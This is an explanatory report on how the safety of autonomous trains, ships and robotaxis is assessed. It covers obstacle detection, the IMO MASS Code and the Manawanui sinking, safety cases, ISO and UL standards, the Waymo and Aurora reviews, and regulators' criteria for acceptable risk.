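Obstacles are hard to detect from a train's stopping distance. A regional train at 160 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop, and at that range an obstacle fills only a small part of a camera image. Human drivers often cannot see far enough to stop in time either, so the standard a machine should meet is open to dispute. Testers could check whether it matches a good driver by comparing the two on the same obstacles. But no practical amount of testing could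 show that it meets SIL 4, and a proof like the one in Paris is no more feasible here than for the perception software in cars.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets even the modest target of missing fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, testers would need it to detect about 3,000 independent obstacles without a miss. Trains rarely meet real obstacles, so most would have to be staged or simulated. Public data are also scarce. OSDaR23, a German dataset released in 2023, contains 45 short sequences recorded with cameras, lidar and radar.

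Germany's safe.trAIn project, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024 with government funding, looked for a way to certify such perception for driverless regional trains. One method from the project, which Schnitzer and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a list of known weaknesses of machine learning, such as training data that do not represent the real railway. For each weakness, developers set checkable requirements, take measures to meet them and collect the results as evidence for a safety case, which an assessor can then inspect. The list may be incomplete, and someone still has to justify the thresholds in the requirements.

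Metros are starting to use machine learning, first for alerts. Toronto's transit agency plans to use AI from late 2026 to detect people on the tracks, according to CityNews' *TTC staff say they’re advancing safety initiatives* (2026). Alerts will go to the control centre, where staff will check the cameras and decide what to do. The agency also hopes to predict who is about to go onto the tracks. Sensors and waist-high barriers would cost about $2 million a station, compared with about $50 million for full platform doors, but staff acknowledge that the cheaper option does not fully prevent people from reaching the track.

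An alert is less effective if staff have to respond before the train stops. Suppose trains approach at 50 km/h every 150 seconds and staff need 20 seconds to look and order a stop. A train would travel nearly 380 metres during that response and the braking that follows, so the alert would come too late for almost a fifth of people who fell at a random moment. If the sensor triggered the brakes itself within a second, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Nuremberg's driverless lines, which have no platform doors, use trackside sensors to stop trains automatically. The drawback is that a false alarm also stops a train.

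The Chinese manufacturer CRRC showed its VELLINK metro train in Berlin in September 2026. The train combines cameras, radar and direct communication between trains with an AI model that plans how the train should run. According to Xataka, the available documents do not make clear how far the AI controls acceleration or braking, or which decisions remain with conventional safety systems. If ordinary train protection can still override the AI, a poor decision by the AI should cause little worse than a delay or a rough ride. But if the AI can extend a movement authority or hold off the emergency brake, CRRC would need safety evidence of a kind that nobody has yet produced for a neural network.

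Amit Livni, whose company is bidding for work on the Tel Aviv metro, told ynet that every carriage, station and tunnel sensor should be able to make decisions if it loses contact with the centre. That would be useful for ventilation or an evacuation, but applying it to train movements would weaken the rule that a train must stop if it doesn't have permission to move.

### The American argument over drivers

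Washington and Los Angeles are now deciding whether to run trains with nobody in the cab. Washington's plan for its Red Line includes barriers to keep passengers off the tracks. Los Angeles wants a new driverless line under the Santa Monica Mountains, with platform doors and shorter, more frequent trains. The line's environmental review is under way.

Supporters of automation say the United States is far behind. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for transit automation, argues in comments quoted by KSL that a road full of obstacles should be much harder to automate than a fixed track. The record of driverless metros abroad supports this, at least for lines with a sealed track. His argument is weaker for converting an old line, where the expense and risk come from replacing signals and adding barriers while trains keep running. Hong Kong's collision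 happened during such a replacement.

Tsuda argues that a fully automatic line is also safer than a mixed one, because a person may overlook an open door and send the train off. The Kuala Lumpur accident somewhat supports the idea that mixing people and automation is risky. But people had to step in there because the automation had failed, and a fully driverless line still needs staff who can step in when that happens.

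The unions' strongest argument is about what happens after something goes wrong. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, calls driverless trains "a catastrophe waiting to happen" and warns that passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. The union has jobs to protect, but the Fort Totten collision shows how staff can help passengers after a crash. A driver could not prevent that collision, but afterwards the operator of the train that was hit walked back through the smoke, moved passengers forward and reported the crash. The operator then asked the control centre to cut the power and went back to help people who were trapped. Power on the neighbouring track stayed on for about 12 minutes after the crash.

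The driverless train in Yokohama crashed at a platform, and station staff boarded it within three minutes. Help could take much longer to reach a train in a tunnel under the Santa Monica Mountains. Clarke says that Washington will still need workers to respond to emergencies. The union's objection depends less on whether someone sits in the cab than on how far those workers would be from a stranded train and whether they could cut the power before passengers climbed down onto the track.

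## Autonomous ships: trials and the first international code

A ship's crew usually has minutes to avoid a collision, so a person on shore could in principle supervise a ship in a way that isn't possible with a car. But ships share open water with fishing boats, ferries and yachts, under rules that leave much to the judgement of the officer in charge. Trials have shown that software can steer a ship along a route for hours, but they provide much less evidence about how safely it deals with other traffic.

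### What the trials have measured

| Vessel | What it did | People on board |
|---|---|---|
| *Falco*, a Finnish car ferry, 2018 | Made one crossing by itself and returned under remote control from about 50 km away | Crew and 80 guests |
| *Suzaku*, a Japanese container ship, 2022 | Sailed 790 km from Tokyo Bay and back | Crew |
| *Prism Courage*, a gas tanker, 2022 | Steered itself for about 10,000 km of a voyage from Texas to South Korea | Crew |
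| *Mayflower*, a 15-metre research vessel, 2022 | Crossed the Atlantic, stopping twice for repairs | Nobody |
| *Yara Birkeland*, from 2022 | Carries fertiliser in containers between two Norwegian ports | Crew |
| *Estelle*, a small Stockholm ferry, from 2023 | Carries passengers across a city waterway | An operator |
| *Olympia Dream Seto*, a Japanese ferry, from December 2025 | Carries passengers to an island in the Inland Sea | Crew |

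The *Suzaku* was part of MEGURI2040, a Japanese programme run by the Nippon Foundation, a charity. The automatic system was in control for about 97 per cent of the outward trip and more than 99 per cent of the return, and it made 107 manoeuvres to avoid other vessels. By the zero-failure rule, 107 manoeuvres without a collision show only that the chance of a collision was below about 3 per cent per manoeuvre, even with a crew on board to prevent one.

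Other trials did not measure safety. The *Prism Courage* used about 7 per cent less fuel under automatic control. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits a Chinese ship, the *Zhi Fei*, with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. A first voyage shows that the system can work, but not how often it would fail.

The second stage of MEGURI2040 used four vessels and two shore control centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). One of the four, the *Olympia Dream Seto*, now runs a commercial service, still with its crew.

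Of the seven vessels in the table, only the *Mayflower* sailed with nobody on board, and its troubles help explain why the others kept their crews. Its first attempt, in 2021, ended after a few days when part of the exhaust broke. In 2022, electrical faults forced it to divert to the Azores and then to Nova Scotia. An engineer on board might have fixed them at sea. Crews also tie up the ship, fight fires and keep watch, and international law has always been written on the assumption that ships have crews. The *Yara Birkeland*'s owners had planned to remove its crew after about two years of trials but missed that date. Kei (2026), an executive at the classification society ABS, which inspects and certifies ships, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones.

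### One crossing under the collision regulations

The 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) set the rules for how ships avoid each other. Suppose ship A is heading north at 15 knots. Ship B is five nautical miles ahead of A and five to its right, heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes. As B approaches, it stays at the same angle off A's bow, which is the standard sign of a collision risk.

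Because B is on A's right, A has to give way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead of B. B has to keep its course and speed so that A can predict where it will be. The obvious solution is for A to turn right and pass behind B. How far apart they pass depends on when A turns and by how much (treating the turn as instantaneous):

| A's turn to the right | 12 minutes before the collision | 4 minutes before |
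|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.4 miles | 0.1 miles |
| 30° | 1.1 miles | 0.4 miles |
| 60° | 2.1 miles | 0.7 miles |

The regulations give no such figures. They require A to act "in ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship", and to make a turn "large enough to be readily apparent" to B. A 10-degree turn might be too small to notice.

The right manoeuvre depends on how the other ship might react as well as on the passing distance. The rule makes the two ships' reactions compatible even when their officers have not spoken. If A turned 30 degrees left 12 minutes before the collision, it would also pass 1.1 miles from B. But if B's officer became worried and turned B 30 degrees to its right at the same moment, the ships would be back on a collision course. If A turned right instead, the same turn by B would widen the gap to 2.1 miles.

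B also has a difficult decision about when to act if A does not respond properly. B may act once A's failure is apparent, and it must act once A can no longer prevent the collision alone. An officer judges when each point has been reached from the size of the ships, the weather and how the other ship is behaving. If a third ship is nearby, A may have to turn for one vessel and hold its course for another. The regulations deal mainly with pairs of ships and leave encounters between more ships to good seamanship.

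### Turning the rules into a score

To test a navigation system in simulation, researchers have to choose the numbers that the regulations leave out. A simple requirement is that the distance $d(t)$ between the ships never falls below a safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$. The score for a simulated encounter is then

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}$$

A positive score is a pass, and a higher score means a wider margin. With a safe distance of half a mile, A's early 30-degree turn to the right scores about +0.6, and the same turn made late scores about −0.1. The early turn to the left also scores +0.6, so testers need separate requirements for passing on the correct side and for turning early and clearly enough. The lowest of these scores can then be the result for the whole encounter.

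In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff, of the Technical University of Munich, wrote the rules for two powered vessels in this kind of formal logic. They evaluated the formal rules on recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels in three US coastal areas. Such records can help testers choose realistic thresholds, although what crews usually do is not always safe.

As on the road, there are far too many possible encounters between ships to test them all. One common benchmark, the Imazu problem, uses 22 encounters with up to three other ships. A system can pass all 22 and still fail in others, especially if its developers tuned it on those 22.

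In 2022 Torben and colleagues in Norway published a way to search the possible encounters more efficiently. After each simulation, a statistical model estimates the scores of the untested encounters and how uncertain those estimates are. The program then tests an encounter that is estimated to be dangerous or whose estimate is uncertain. It stops when it finds a failure or when the estimates rule out any remaining failure with enough confidence. The method found failures in the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel that would have been hard to find by hand. Like the Michigan team's method for cars, it assumes that similar cases have similar results, which may not be true where a system switches from one manoeuvre to another. No such score can fully measure good seamanship, because testers can score only the parts of it they have managed to define.

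### The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*

A much simpler kind of automation sank a New Zealand navy ship, the *Manawanui*, in October 2024. It was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. At about 6:15 pm it was half a nautical mile from the reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, according to DCN's *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (2025). The crew tried to turn right, but the ship kept going straight.

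The court of inquiry found that the crew of HMNZS Manawanui did not realise the autopilot was still on, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). They thought that the thrusters, which steer the ship, had failed. The ship hit a Samoan reef at 11 knots, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* reports that the crew did not make the standard check that the ship was under manual control, and disengaged the autopilot only at 6:27 pm. Everyone on board survived, but the ship sank the next day.

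A ship covers half a mile in five minutes at 6 knots and in just under three at 11 knots. The crew had far more time than a driver would, but they spent it on the wrong problem. A supervisor on shore could make the same mistake, and would have less information because they cannot feel how the ship is moving.

NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and distraction, so the autopilot was not the only cause. A better-trained crew might have checked the autopilot first, but the check would not have been needed if the ship had switched to manual control whenever someone moved the controls.

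### What the MASS Code asks for

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. It covers cargo ships, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage, so it would not apply to the *Manawanui* or to Japan's new ferry. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional one to be. The Code applies to each function separately instead of sorting ships by the four degrees of autonomy. For example, a ship might navigate by itself while people on shore run its engines.

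The Code is goal-based, meaning it states what a system should achieve and leaves the design to the builder. For example, a navigation system should follow COLREG to avoid collisions. Its decisions should be "timely", rest on an assessment of the risk, and not create another intolerable danger. The Code leaves "timely" undefined, just as COLREG does "ample time", so each country's maritime authority has to decide what evidence to accept.

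Approval has five steps: a preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The applicant describes how the ship will work and the conditions it can handle, then assesses the risks. The assessment should cover single failures and events that could affect several systems at once, which can also undermine a runtime checker. The ship should have independent layers of protection, and more layers where the risk is greater. If new software or a change in operations alters the original assumptions, the applicant should repeat the affected part of the assessment.

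A ship that leaves its permitted conditions should enter a "fallback state", the Code's counterpart to a minimal risk condition. The Code does not specify that state. A ship might hold its position in open water or anchor near a coast, but stopping in a busy channel could be more dangerous than continuing. Depending on the risk, a ship may need more than one fallback state available at all times.

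In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, engineer Liam Talbot says that setting the limits of safe operation and the fallback may be the most complex part of the Code. Talbot asks which measurements define those limits, how a ship would detect that it was approaching them, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. These questions are hard to answer for a coastal survey vessel, and harder for a harbour tug working among crewed ships. Talbot still supports a goal-based code because the technology is changing too fast for detailed technical rules.

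### Control from the shore

A remote operations centre is a place on shore from which people can run some or all of a ship's functions. Under the Code, it needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and its operators should meet at least the qualification standards that international rules set for seafarers. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which one has control. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. These provisions address the kind of confusion that sank the *Manawanui*, although people still have to check the display.

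A ship's master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from shore, which is allowed only if nobody is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time and each has time to understand the situation before taking over.

A master on shore can intervene only while the communication link works. The Code calls for a link that keeps its full capacity after any single failure, and for constant monitoring of its quality. If the link still fails, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. The master is then still responsible for the ship, but only its own software can control it, so the fallback needs to be safe without human help.

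The Code lets a maritime authority treat a shore centre as if it were directly connected to the ship's bridge, so that existing rules on keeping watch can apply there. According to IMO, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. The committee's working group kept the provision, which is optional.

### Liability, and one master with several ships

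The Code makes the master responsible for the ship, but it does not settle who pays after an accident. In most collisions, a shipowner is liable only if the owner or crew was at fault. Fault may be hard to prove if approved software made a bad decision while everyone followed the procedures. At the May meeting, one delegation wanted the Code to stress liability, possibly including strict liability, under which owners pay without proof of fault, for the more autonomous ships.

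The main reply is that a safety code is the wrong place to settle liability, and the IMO's Legal Committee has its own work programme on autonomous ships. The MASS Code does require companies to keep their software auditable and traceable. Ships should also store records of their automated decisions for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. These measures should help establish what went wrong, but a victim would still have to prove fault under existing law.

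The Code limits each ship to one master at a time, but it does not limit how many ships one master may have. Suppose each ship needs the master's full attention for half an hour once a day, at a random time. The number of clashes, when two ships need the same master at once, rises much faster than the number of ships:

| Ships per master | Average time between clashes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 24 days |
| 3 | 8 days |
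| 5 | 2.4 days |
| 10 | 13 hours |

Storms and satellite failures would make clashes more common, because they can affect several ships at once.

The Code relies on staffing plans to prevent this. Each ship needs its own document setting the minimum crew, on board or on shore. A centre with several ships also needs a watchkeeping plan approved by every maritime authority that issued one of those documents. Adding even a second ship may require a new review. If a ship has an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of it until the emergency is over. This is a sensible safeguard if another qualified master can take over the remaining ships, but the Code does not specify how many reserve masters a centre should have.

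### What happens next

The Code is voluntary for now. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The IMO agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

Before then, governments and companies are meant to report what they learn from using the voluntary version. In May, the working group ran out of time to decide what data they should collect, and the committee invited proposals for its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The reporting system was therefore still undecided in early December. If the committee asked for hours sailed, encounters with other ships, lost links and human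 interventions in a common format, the trials could start to produce failure rates instead of a list of successful voyages.

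## Safety cases, standards and audits

Before a company lets a vehicle drive itself, it has to weigh proofs, simulations, track tests and crash records, and there is no obvious way to combine them. A safety case joins them into one argument that the vehicle is safe enough to use. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear and rail industries use them too.

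A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is anything that helps determine whether the claim is true, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. Aurora separates product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results carefully.

### A worked case: stopping for school buses

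Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car illegally passes a stopped school bus in no more than one of every 100,000 encounters. The number is invented, and a real case would have to defend it, perhaps by comparing it with how often human drivers do the same. The company then breaks the claim into smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus and its signals | Recordings of buses at dawn, in rain and half hidden by vans | A kind of bus that the software keeps missing |
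| It stops and stays stopped until the signals end | Simulated encounters, and track tests with a real bus and dummies | A run in which the car stops and then drives on |
| It can brake even if a part fails | Fault analysis, and tests with one brake circuit switched off | A single fault that disables both circuits |
| Remote staff cannot send it past the bus | Drills in which agents answer staged questions | A wrong answer that the car obeys |
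| An update does not change any of this | The same tests, repeated on every release | Violations that begin after an update |

The argument is that a car can pass the bus illegally only if it fails to detect the bus, makes a wrong decision, cannot brake or follows bad advice, and that updates do not add to these risks. If somebody finds another cause, such as an intruder tampering with the software, the argument fails even though all the evidence in the table is correct.

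Data from the road can disprove this claim much faster than they can prove it. The zero-failure rule requires about 300,000 encounters without a violation, which would take the company nearly two years if its fleet had 3,000 encounters a week. But if the claim were true, that fleet would have two or more violations in any given four weeks less than 1 per cent of the time, so two violations in a month would be a good reason to reject it.

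Waymo's violations came from a software update and, in at least one case, from a remote agent's wrong answer. Engineers use hazard analysis to try to identify such causes beforehand.

### Finding hazards with STPA

Older hazard analysis methods mostly deal with what happens when a part breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, also covers accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly.

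The analysts first name the loss they want to prevent, here an injured child, and the hazard that could lead to it, a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. Then they draw a diagram of who controls what. The remote agent advises the driving software, which commands the brakes and steering. Information flows back from the sensors to the software and from the cameras to the agent. For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. For the command "drive on", the answers might be:

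| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car stays put after the bus has left and blocks an ambulance |
| Given when it should not be | The car drives on while the stop arm is out |
| Given too early or too late | The car drives on as the arm folds in, with a child still in the road |
| Continued too long or ended too soon | The car keeps going on a permission it received before the bus's lights came on |

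Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. Even with no broken parts, the car might drive on while the stop arm is out because the agent judged from a picture taken before the arm moved, or because the software gives an agent's answer priority over its own sensors. The analysts can then write new requirements, for example that the software must look for a stop arm again just before moving and must ignore an answer more than a few seconds old. Each requirement becomes a claim that the safety case must support.

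STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is, and its results still depend on the analysts' imagination. But the diagram makes them consider the remote agent and the update process, which they could easily miss if they searched for broken parts instead.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid that harm. Losing the brakes on a freeway gets the highest grade, especially in a driverless car, where nobody can pull the handbrake. At that grade, random hardware faults should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours. A common solution is to duplicate parts. Aurora's trucks, for example, have backup braking, steering, power and computing.

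ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as in Tempe, where Uber's software worked as designed but kept discarding the pedestrian's tracking history. Engineers sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the vehicle can handle them. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* gives examples for trucks. A disabled vehicle on the shoulder is known and safe. Ice is known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. A helicopter landing on the highway would be unknown but probably safe, because the software should steer around an object it was never trained to recognise.

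Developers aim to shrink the remaining group, which is both unknown and unsafe, through brainstorming, simulation and road tests. Aurora's example is a developer who has never considered that a truck might carry wind-turbine blades. Any such example has to be artificial, because a hazard is no longer unknown once a developer can name it.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain, with long lists of things to consider. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, wrote it with the engineering firm Edge Case Research. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined a draft and found that a company claiming its perception works well enough must report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The standard doesn't prescribe the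 tests. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that it also leaves the writer of the safety case to define what "safe" means. Two companies could therefore both follow UL 4600 while accepting very different risks.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine-learned components. UL gives the example of a learned model that misses or misidentifies an animal on the road. The developer might trace the error to training data with too few animals at night, then require a minimum number of such images. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the field too fast-changing, for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. Not every learned component needs all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies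 only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, because that software has no complex sensors that could misread a scene.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing and testing a complete Level 3 or Level 4 system and on what happens after deployment. A company making the school-bus claim would have to plan how to test the car before launch and how to detect violations on the road. ISO says the specification exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it appeared in April 2025, which would include those with which Waymo and Aurora began driverless service. By February 2026, ISO had marked both this document and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

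### Waymo's release criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds a safety case, but Waymo has not published the case itself. For each test method, Waymo has to argue that the pass mark is reasonable and that the evidence that the car meets it is credible. The arguments go into a table with columns for the evidence, its limitations and any counter-arguments.

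Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before approving a release. Several concern how the car drives:

- its predicted crash rate, compared with a human benchmark
- its handling of emergencies that others cause, compared with a benchmark such as the attentive-driver model
- how often it stops in a bad place or gets stranded
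- how well it obeys traffic law.

Other criteria concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses and dealt with known bugs. For traffic laws, including the requirement to stop for school buses, engineers turn each rule into requirements they can test, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and check the car's success rate per encounter against a target. Waymo announced the criteria in June 2025, but its checks did not catch a fault in an update that August that made its cars drive past school buses.

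The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on total mileage, less driving in some cities or a slower roll-out. The board has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases.

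Relying on judgement is reasonable, because a crash rate and a list of unresolved bugs have no common unit. But Waymo leaves its numerical targets out of the published criteria, because it says industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can see what Waymo checks, but not how good a result has to be. Waymo also says it sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, though only people with access to its records can verify this. Doing so should make it harder to lower a target to let a release through.

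### Aurora's 500 claims

Aurora published its general framework of claims in 2021 and adapts it to each kind of operation. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for a truck with an operator on board, almost 500 for one without, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. When there is an operator, much of the argument concerns whether that person is well trained and can take over. For a driverless truck, Aurora has to show that the truck can handle by itself each fault and hazard the operator would have handled.

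Each claim goes to a team, which gathers the evidence. Other staff assess whether the evidence is sufficient, and a Safety Review Board of senior executives approves or rejects the whole case. If the truck fails to meet a requirement in testing, Aurora says its staff may fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the board may accept the risk, as most engineering projects do with some risks. A completed safety case can therefore include requirements the truck did not meet, and readers of the public framework cannot tell which.

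Aurora has described evidence from simulations of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks that happened between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. Its software avoided all 29 crashes in which it could have replaced the vehicle that initiated the crash. Like Waymo's perfect score in the same role in Chandler, this mainly shows that the software does not make the mistakes those drivers made.

### What outside reviewers examined

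Both companies have had outsiders review their safety cases, and both reviews were favourable:

| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | TÜV SÜD, a German testing company | Edge Case, the firm that helped write UL 4600 |
| Date | Announced in November 2025 | Early 2026, over three months |
| What it examined | How Waymo writes and manages its safety case, using policy documents and staff interviews | The structure of the whole case and a sample of its claims |
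| Compared with | An industry best practice and the assurance standard ISO 15026-2 | UL 4600, ISO 26262 and federal guidance, among others |
| Who paid | Not stated | Aurora hired Edge Case |
| What the companies released | A summary by Waymo | A press release |

Waymo (2025) says that TÜV SÜD also audited its remote assistance and spent several days on site watching the work. Waymo announced this in the same month that it was replacing software that had let its cars drive past school buses. The two are compatible because an auditor can find that a company manages its safety case well without testing whether the car stops. But a passenger who hears that the safety case passed an independent audit could easily think the auditors had tested the car.

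Edge Case went further, choosing for itself which of Aurora's claims to check against the evidence. It did not say how many it checked. A random sample of 50 out of 500 claims, for example, would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one bad claim if 25 were bad, but only a 10 per cent chance if just one was. Sampling is therefore better at detecting careless work throughout a case than at finding a single fatal mistake. Reviewers can improve their chances by concentrating on the riskiest claims.

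The strongest objection to the review is that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing its reports. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they check, but their independence rules would bar a client's chief executive from their boards.

Edge Case also has a double role at Torc, another driverless-truck developer. FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case* reports that Edge Case is helping Torc with its safety case and will also independently assess Torc's safety framework. Having helped with the safety case, Edge Case is badly placed to notice what it leaves out.

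Few firms understand these systems well enough to review them, so some overlap may be hard to avoid. The companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the full reports, including any problems the reviewers found. Even then, reviewers would lack an agreed method. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) says systematic ways of evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

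### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

Leveson is also a leading critic of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) summarises Leveson's alternative, that developers should try to show how the system could become unsafe. STPA is a way of doing that.

Waymo added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments in response to this criticism. It also has safety experts write the case separately from the people who run the tests, and an internal reviewer checks it for bias. These are useful precautions, but Favarò and colleagues describe the counter-argument column as a place to record alternatives and why Waymo rejected them, so every entry is an objection Waymo believes it has answered. A list of objections it has not yet answered, each with the test that would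 settle it, would protect better against bias.

A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger that destroyed it. The review also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A driverless-vehicle company with a good crash record could make the same mistake.

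The main safeguard is to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims and reopen a claim when its indicator crosses a threshold. Aurora gives the example of hard braking. One hard stop may be good driving, but if hard stops become more frequent, engineers should find out why. For the school-bus claim, the indicator could be violations per month, with a threshold of two. The company has to set the threshold in advance, because otherwise it can dismiss each violation as an isolated incident.

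Indicators are less help with hazards that nobody has thought of. One of Waymo's criteria tracks how quickly new kinds of dangerous situation turn up. A method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised can turn such a record into an estimate. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of events}}$$

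If a fleet has logged 10,000 dangerous situations, and 30 kinds have appeared only once, about 0.3 per cent of future situations will be of a new kind. If the fleet logs 1,000 a month, the company should expect about three new kinds in the next month. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so it would not apply to a new city, and it does not measure how deadly the new kinds will be.

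### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) describes the evidence as inconclusive and cites two reasons from the researchers Sujan and Habli. Industries that use safety cases have few accidents, which makes any effect hard to detect, and companies write the cases so differently that a study could not compare them fairly. Accident inquiries such as Haddon-Cave's can show that a safety case failed, but they don't cover accidents that good safety cases prevented.

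Robotaxi fleets could provide better evidence, because they have many more minor crashes and traffic violations than the nuclear industry has accidents. Researchers could ask assessors to rate how well a company has supported each claim, then see whether the lowest-rated claims are the ones that fail on the road. They would need a company to show them its whole safety case.

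## How regulators decide what evidence is enough

A safety case ends in the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Somebody has to decide what "acceptably" means and whether the evidence is good enough. Governments and industries use several criteria that sound alike, but the same fleet can pass one and fail another.

### How safe is safe enough

| Criterion | What it requires | Where it is used |
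|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Less harm than human drivers cause over the same distance | A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 |
| Careful and competent driver | At least the safety of a person who drives attentively and well | British law and the UN regulation of 2026 |
| No unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would find unacceptable | US vehicle law and ISO 26262 |
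| Equivalence | At least the overall safety of comparable systems already running | French railways |
| Reasonable practicability | Every further precaution, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | British safety law, including railways |

Suppose that on certain streets the average driver causes 12 deaths per billion miles, a careful driver causes 6, and a robotaxi fleet causes 8. The fleet is safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. If a rival fleet causes only 4, the first fleet also fails the equivalence test, which gets stricter whenever a safer system enters service.

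Reasonable practicability depends on what more the company could do to reduce risk. If engineers could spend $1 million to fix a fault that would otherwise kill one person, the company would have to fix it, because the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. A fleet with a far better safety record than any human driver would still fail this test if its owner left such a fault unfixed.

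The "no unreasonable risk" standard sets no numerical limit. A regulator or court can therefore apply it to a hazard that nobody has measured, such as a car driving past a school bus, but a company cannot be sure in advance that it will meet the standard.

The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, because crash records include everyone. To use a careful driver as the standard, companies have to build a model of one, as Waymo does with its attentive-driver model. Under guidance proposed for the UN regulation, manufacturers would explain how they define the careful driver, and no method would count as better than another, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using quite different models of a careful driver.

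### Whether a good average is enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that a vehicle can reduce harm overall and still not be safe. A person who kills someone by running a red light is still to blame, even after twenty years of careful driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer that does the same.

A good average can also hide risk that has moved from one group to another. Suppose human drivers kill 70 car occupants and 30 pedestrians over some distance, while driverless cars kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths halve, but deaths rise by a third among pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the service. Waymo's record shows no such shift, since its cars injure far fewer pedestrians too, but another company's record might.

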